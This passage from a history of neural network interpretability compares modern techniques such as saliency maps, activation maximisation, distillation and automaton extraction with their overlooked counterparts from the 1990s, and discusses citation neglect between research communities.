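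According to *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming* (Lu, Kita and Nishikawa, 1999), Williams introduced inversion, and Linden and Kindermann "independently rediscovered" it. The rediscovery came by 1989, while research on networks was at its height, so researchers can miss one another's work even without a decline. Lu and colleagues also describe later versions of inversion, including one that adds a penalty to keep the input it finds close to a chosen one.

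That penalty also reappeared in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which generated a typical image for each class by maximising S(I) − λ‖I‖², where S(I) is the network's score for the class on image I and λ sets how heavily to penalise large pixel values. The two penalties are identical if the chosen input is a blank image and the earlier penalty is the squared distance from it. Simonyan and colleagues credited the method to Erhan's group and didn't mention that it was a reinvention, though they may not have known.

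### Two kinds of saliency map

The same 2013 paper introduced a map, called a saliency map, that marks the pixels that matter most to a network's answer. Mørch, Kjems and colleagues had already used the name for maps of the brain in *Visualization of Neural Networks Using Saliency Maps* (1995). They trained a network on 64 scans of eight people to predict how often each person's eyes were moving, and the map highlighted the visual cortex. The map for a second network, which told resting people from people moving their fingers, highlighted the part of the cortex that controls movement.

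Yet the two maps measure different things:

- **1995:** saliency of input i = (training error without input i) − (training error with it)
- **2013:** saliency of pixel i in one image = |∂S/∂Iᵢ|, the size of the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel

Suppose a network has learned the function 2x₁ + x₂ perfectly. In the training cases, x₁ is always 0.1 or −0.1 and x₂ is always 1 or −1. The derivatives are 2 and 1, so the 2013 measure rates x₁ as twice as important. Removing x₁ changes every output by 0.2, and removing x₂ changes every output by 1. The squared errors are 0.04 and 1, so the 1995 measure rates x₂ as 25 times as important. The 2013 map shows where a small change would most affect the score of one image, while the 1995 map shows which inputs the network's accuracy depended on across the whole training set.

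The maps also differ in how much computation they require. Mørch's group would have had to retrain the network once for each of the 34,863 points in the scan to follow their definition strictly. They instead used an approximation based on derivatives, which they found became more accurate as the number of inputs grew. The 2013 map needs one backward pass for each image. Simonyan and colleagues tested it by locating objects in photographs with a network trained only on which objects were present, not where they were. Their method failed on 46.4 per cent of test images, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winner of that year's competition, which had been trained on marked locations.

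Simonyan's group did not cite the 1995 paper. They credited a 2010 paper by Baehrens and others with a similar technique for Bayesian classifiers. The techniques are similar but compute different quantities, and the 2013 map is more closely related to the older technique of inversion. The derivative that makes up the map is the one an inversion program would calculate at its first step if it started from the photograph and adjusted it to raise the class score.

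The 1995 measure from Mørch's group assessed inputs in much the way that Mozer and Smolensky had measured the relevance of hidden units. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) covered parts of an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed. This is closer to the 1995 measure than the newer saliency maps of the same year are, though it measures the change in output for one image instead of the change in training error. Zeiler and Fergus also had a method for tracing a unit's activation back to the image. Simonyan and colleagues, who had arrived at their own method within months of them, showed that the two compute almost the same derivative, differing only in one step at the units that set negative totals to zero.

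### Training a second model on the first one's answers

TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1995, queried a network and grew a decision tree from its outputs. Since 2006 other researchers have trained one model on the outputs of another, usually to save computing time. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) credits the idea to a 2006 paper by Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, who had compressed the knowledge of a large group of models into a single small one.

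The second model in distillation learns from the first one's probabilities instead of its single best answer. A network produces a score zᵢ for each class, and a formula called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The temperature, T, is normally 1. If a picture of a 2 scores 5 for "2", 2 for "3" and −1 for "7", the probabilities at a temperature of 1 are 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002. At a temperature of 5, they are 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. The higher temperature gives the small model a much clearer signal that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7, whereas TREPAN would have recorded only the answer "2".

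Hinton and colleagues trained a large network that made 67 errors on the 10,000 MNIST test images. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained in the ordinary way, but 74 when it was also trained on the large network's output probabilities at a temperature of 20. In another test, they removed every 3 from the images used for this transfer. After they corrected one bias term, the small network still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test set. Its only information about 3s came from the probabilities that the large network had assigned to that class for images of other digits.

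Hinton's group suggested that a tendency to equate a model's knowledge with its weights had held distillation back. They argued that this knowledge is better thought of as a mapping from inputs to outputs, a view that pedagogical rule extraction had relied on since the early 1990s. Distillation resembles TREPAN but is not a reinvention of it, because it produces another network, usually as hard to interpret as the first, and its purpose is to reduce the computation needed to run a model.

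In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) trained a decision tree to imitate a neural network because they wanted to use the tree to explain decisions. Each branching point calculates a weighted sum of all the inputs and passes it through a sigmoid, which gives the probability of going right. Each leaf stores a fixed probability for every class. For MNIST, they trained a tree of depth 8 partly on the true labels and partly on a network's predictions. It classified 96.76 per cent of new digits correctly, compared with 94.45 per cent for a tree trained on the labels alone and 99.21 per cent for the network.

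"Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree" (2017) follows the same plan as TREPAN, training a decision tree to imitate a neural network, but does not cite it. From that period, it cites a 1994 paper on trees with soft branches. Unlike TREPAN, it uses probabilities as targets and trains all the branches together instead of choosing one test at a time. It also suggests labelling artificial cases generated by a model that imitates the real data, which would have reduced TREPAN's tendency to create cases unlike any real one.

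Frosst and Hinton did not report fidelity, or how often the tree agreed with the network, but the accuracies set limits on it. On MNIST, the two must have agreed on between 96.0 and 97.6 per cent of the test digits. On a set of capital letters described by numerical measurements, the tree was right 81.0 per cent of the time and the networks it learned from 95.9 per cent, so they gave different answers for at least one letter in seven. These differences matter little if the tree replaces the network, as Frosst and Hinton intended, but they would matter a great deal to anyone who used the tree to explain the networks.

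The tree is also hard to read when its inputs aren't images. A decision passes through eight branching points, and on MNIST each one weighs all 784 pixels. A reader can look at these weights as eight pictures, but for data that don't form a picture, the same explanation would be eight long lists of numbers. By contrast, each of TREPAN's tests used only a few features.

Changes of vocabulary may have hidden the older work. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) lists five names for this kind of transfer, including model compression, mimicking models and teacher-student models, and traces them back to 2005, but rule extraction is not among them. The old division between pedagogical and decompositional methods has also returned under other names. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) points out that learning a decision tree from queries alone is hard, and offers a faster algorithm that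 also uses the network's internal representation, a decompositional idea in a field that had mostly worked with outputs. The algorithm assumes that each intermediate step of the tree can be read from a weighted sum of the hidden activations.

### Automata from recurrent networks, again

Automaton extraction reappeared in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017). The paper cited the 1993 paper by Zeng, Goodman and Smyth on networks with discrete states, a 1996 paper on extracting rules from recurrent networks, and Jacobsson's 2005 review. It also cited *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, which describes the kind of algorithm that Kolen had presented as an alternative to networks. Weiss's group used a trained network to answer the algorithm's queries.

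An algorithm of this kind tests whether particular strings belong to the language, proposes an automaton, and revises it when given a string that the automaton gets wrong. It also defines states by their future outputs, as Kolen said one should. In the earlier example of a network with one state unit, a coarse grid put the activations after "1" and "10" in the same cell. The algorithm can tell them apart by adding "00" to each string, since the network accepts "100" but rejects "1000".

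Running a network on a single string gives its answer for that string. Finding a string on which the network disagrees with a proposed automaton is harder, since there are infinitely many to try. Even if the two agreed on every string, that would show only that they give the same answers, not that they reach them in the same way, which was the other half of Kolen's worry.

Wang, Giles and others published a journal version of their 2017 evaluation in 2018. *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions* (2022) still cites the 1993 paper on discrete states, along with the work by Weiss's group. Automaton extraction had a recent review, a founder who was still publishing, and search terms from automata theory that had not changed since the 1950s. Any of these could explain why its literature survived, and the other techniques lacked at least the stable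 search terms.

| Later work | Earlier counterpart | Same computation? | Cites the counterpart? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erhan and colleagues, activation maximisation | Inversion | Nearly | No | Reinvention |
| Simonyan and colleagues, saliency maps | Saliency maps of Mørch and colleagues | No | No | Resemblance |
| Hinton and colleagues, distillation | TREPAN | Only the use of a model's answers | No | Resemblance |
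| Frosst and Hinton, soft decision trees | TREPAN | Same plan, different tree | No | Reinvention of the plan |
| Weiss and colleagues, queries to networks | Automaton extraction of the 1990s | Same goal, different algorithm | Yes | Acknowledged revival |

The four papers that did not cite their earlier counterparts all cited other work from the 1990s. Erhan's group cited a 1996 paper on natural images, and Simonyan's group cited a 1998 paper on convolutional networks. The papers on distillation and soft trees cited work from 1991 and 1994 on mixtures of experts, which divide a task among several small models. So these researchers remembered the decade's data and architectures but not its methods for looking inside networks.

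### Neglect of the 1990s and neglect of contemporaries

Complaints that interpretability researchers ignore earlier work are usually about work much more recent than the techniques in this section. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two groups that came to study the inside of language models with little contact. One group worked in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. It has published on the subject since 2016 and held a popular workshop since 2018. The other group called its work mechanistic interpretability, a term Chris Olah coined in 2020 to distinguish his study of image classifiers from saliency maps.

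The mechanistic group turned to language models in 2021. Many of its members came from outside the field, often because they feared that advanced AI could threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, forums and chat servers, and many researchers in natural language processing did not know they existed.

Conflict began when the newcomers started publishing at academic conferences. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the 2018 workshop, complained in 2023 that one paper did not engage with a large body of work from the previous five years. Others accused the newcomers of reinventing existing tools. For example, Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, wrote a popular guide in which he credited a technique called activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

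According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often begin their reading on language models in 2021 or 2022. Their own history of the overlooked earlier work starts with researchers in natural language processing, who published focused analyses of linguistic structure in neural models "as early as 2016". Elman had done this kind of analysis in 1990, when he looked for nouns and verbs in the activations of a recurrent network. The 2016 starting date is defensible, since Saphra and Wiegreffe were writing about a community and Elman was a cognitive scientist.

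The two kinds of neglect have different causes. In 2023 the two groups published in different places, but both were active, so a complaint on social media could reach the people concerned. By 2009, judging by publication lists, most of the researchers who had presented rule extraction work at NIPS had left the subject, and the older techniques had names that few people would have searched for.

*Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, a 2025 online post, argues that mechanistic interpretability took almost all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and connectionism, including the ideas that networks represent things and that a representation can spread over many units. It acknowledges in a footnote that the field arguably started with the 1986 backpropagation paper, and calls the usual cut-off around 2012 understandable but somewhat arbitrary.

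The replies raised other issues. One commenter with a background in neuroscience doubted that these were neuroscientific ideas, since neuroscience and artificial intelligence were more closely mixed when the ideas appeared. Another, like Belinkov, complained about the neglect of contemporary work, asking why mechanistic researchers mostly ignored research on explainable AI and causal discovery outside their own community.

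### Did later researchers need the older work?

Some researchers worked on neural networks throughout this period, which complicates the claim that the field forgot its earlier techniques. Hinton co-wrote the 1986 analysis of the family-tree network, the 1991 paper on mixtures of experts, and both papers on distillation. Bengio co-wrote the 1998 paper on convolutional networks and the paper on activation maximisation. Their continued work kept training methods and architectures in use, but later papers still did not cite the earlier work on inversion or TREPAN.

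Frosst and Hinton deliberately rejected one older approach, writing that "it seems wise to abandon the idea" of explaining a deep network's decisions through its individual hidden units. One can see what activates a unit in the first hidden layer and how a unit in the last one affects the output, but the effect of a unit in between depends on all the others in its layer. Thirty-one years earlier, Hinton and his colleagues had interpreted three of the six units in such a middle layer, in a network small enough to make this worth trying.

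The argument that large networks needed new methods anyway, which Mueller's group made about rule extraction, is weaker for techniques that use derivatives. Each step of inversion takes about one forward and one backward pass, whatever the size of the network, and Simonyan's group applied nearly the same computation to a network trained on 1.2 million photographs. Erhan's group had trouble because of larger images, not more hidden units. Inversion and activation maximisation are easy to invent, since anyone who has written a backpropagation program has nearly all the code, so not knowing the older papers on these techniques probably did little harm.

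In the comments on the 2025 post, its author took a similar view, that familiarity with the older fields might have saved mechanistic researchers some time, but not "a huge amount". One case in the post suggests that they lost more time than this. Researchers who tried to label the units of deep networks one at a time found that many units respond to several unrelated things. According to *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, this caused a crisis in the field, even though neuroscientists had been reporting cells that do this since perhaps 1998. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had also described a network in which every unit helped to represent many people. Olah drew attention to the problem in 2018, and the post reports little concrete progress on it until 2022.

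As a remedy, researchers then adopted sparse dictionary learning, which describes each pattern of activation as the sum of a few items from a long learned list. The post traces the method to Olshausen and Field's 1996 work on vision. Their paper is the oldest item in the reference list of Erhan and colleagues, who had used it in 2009 as a source of photographs.
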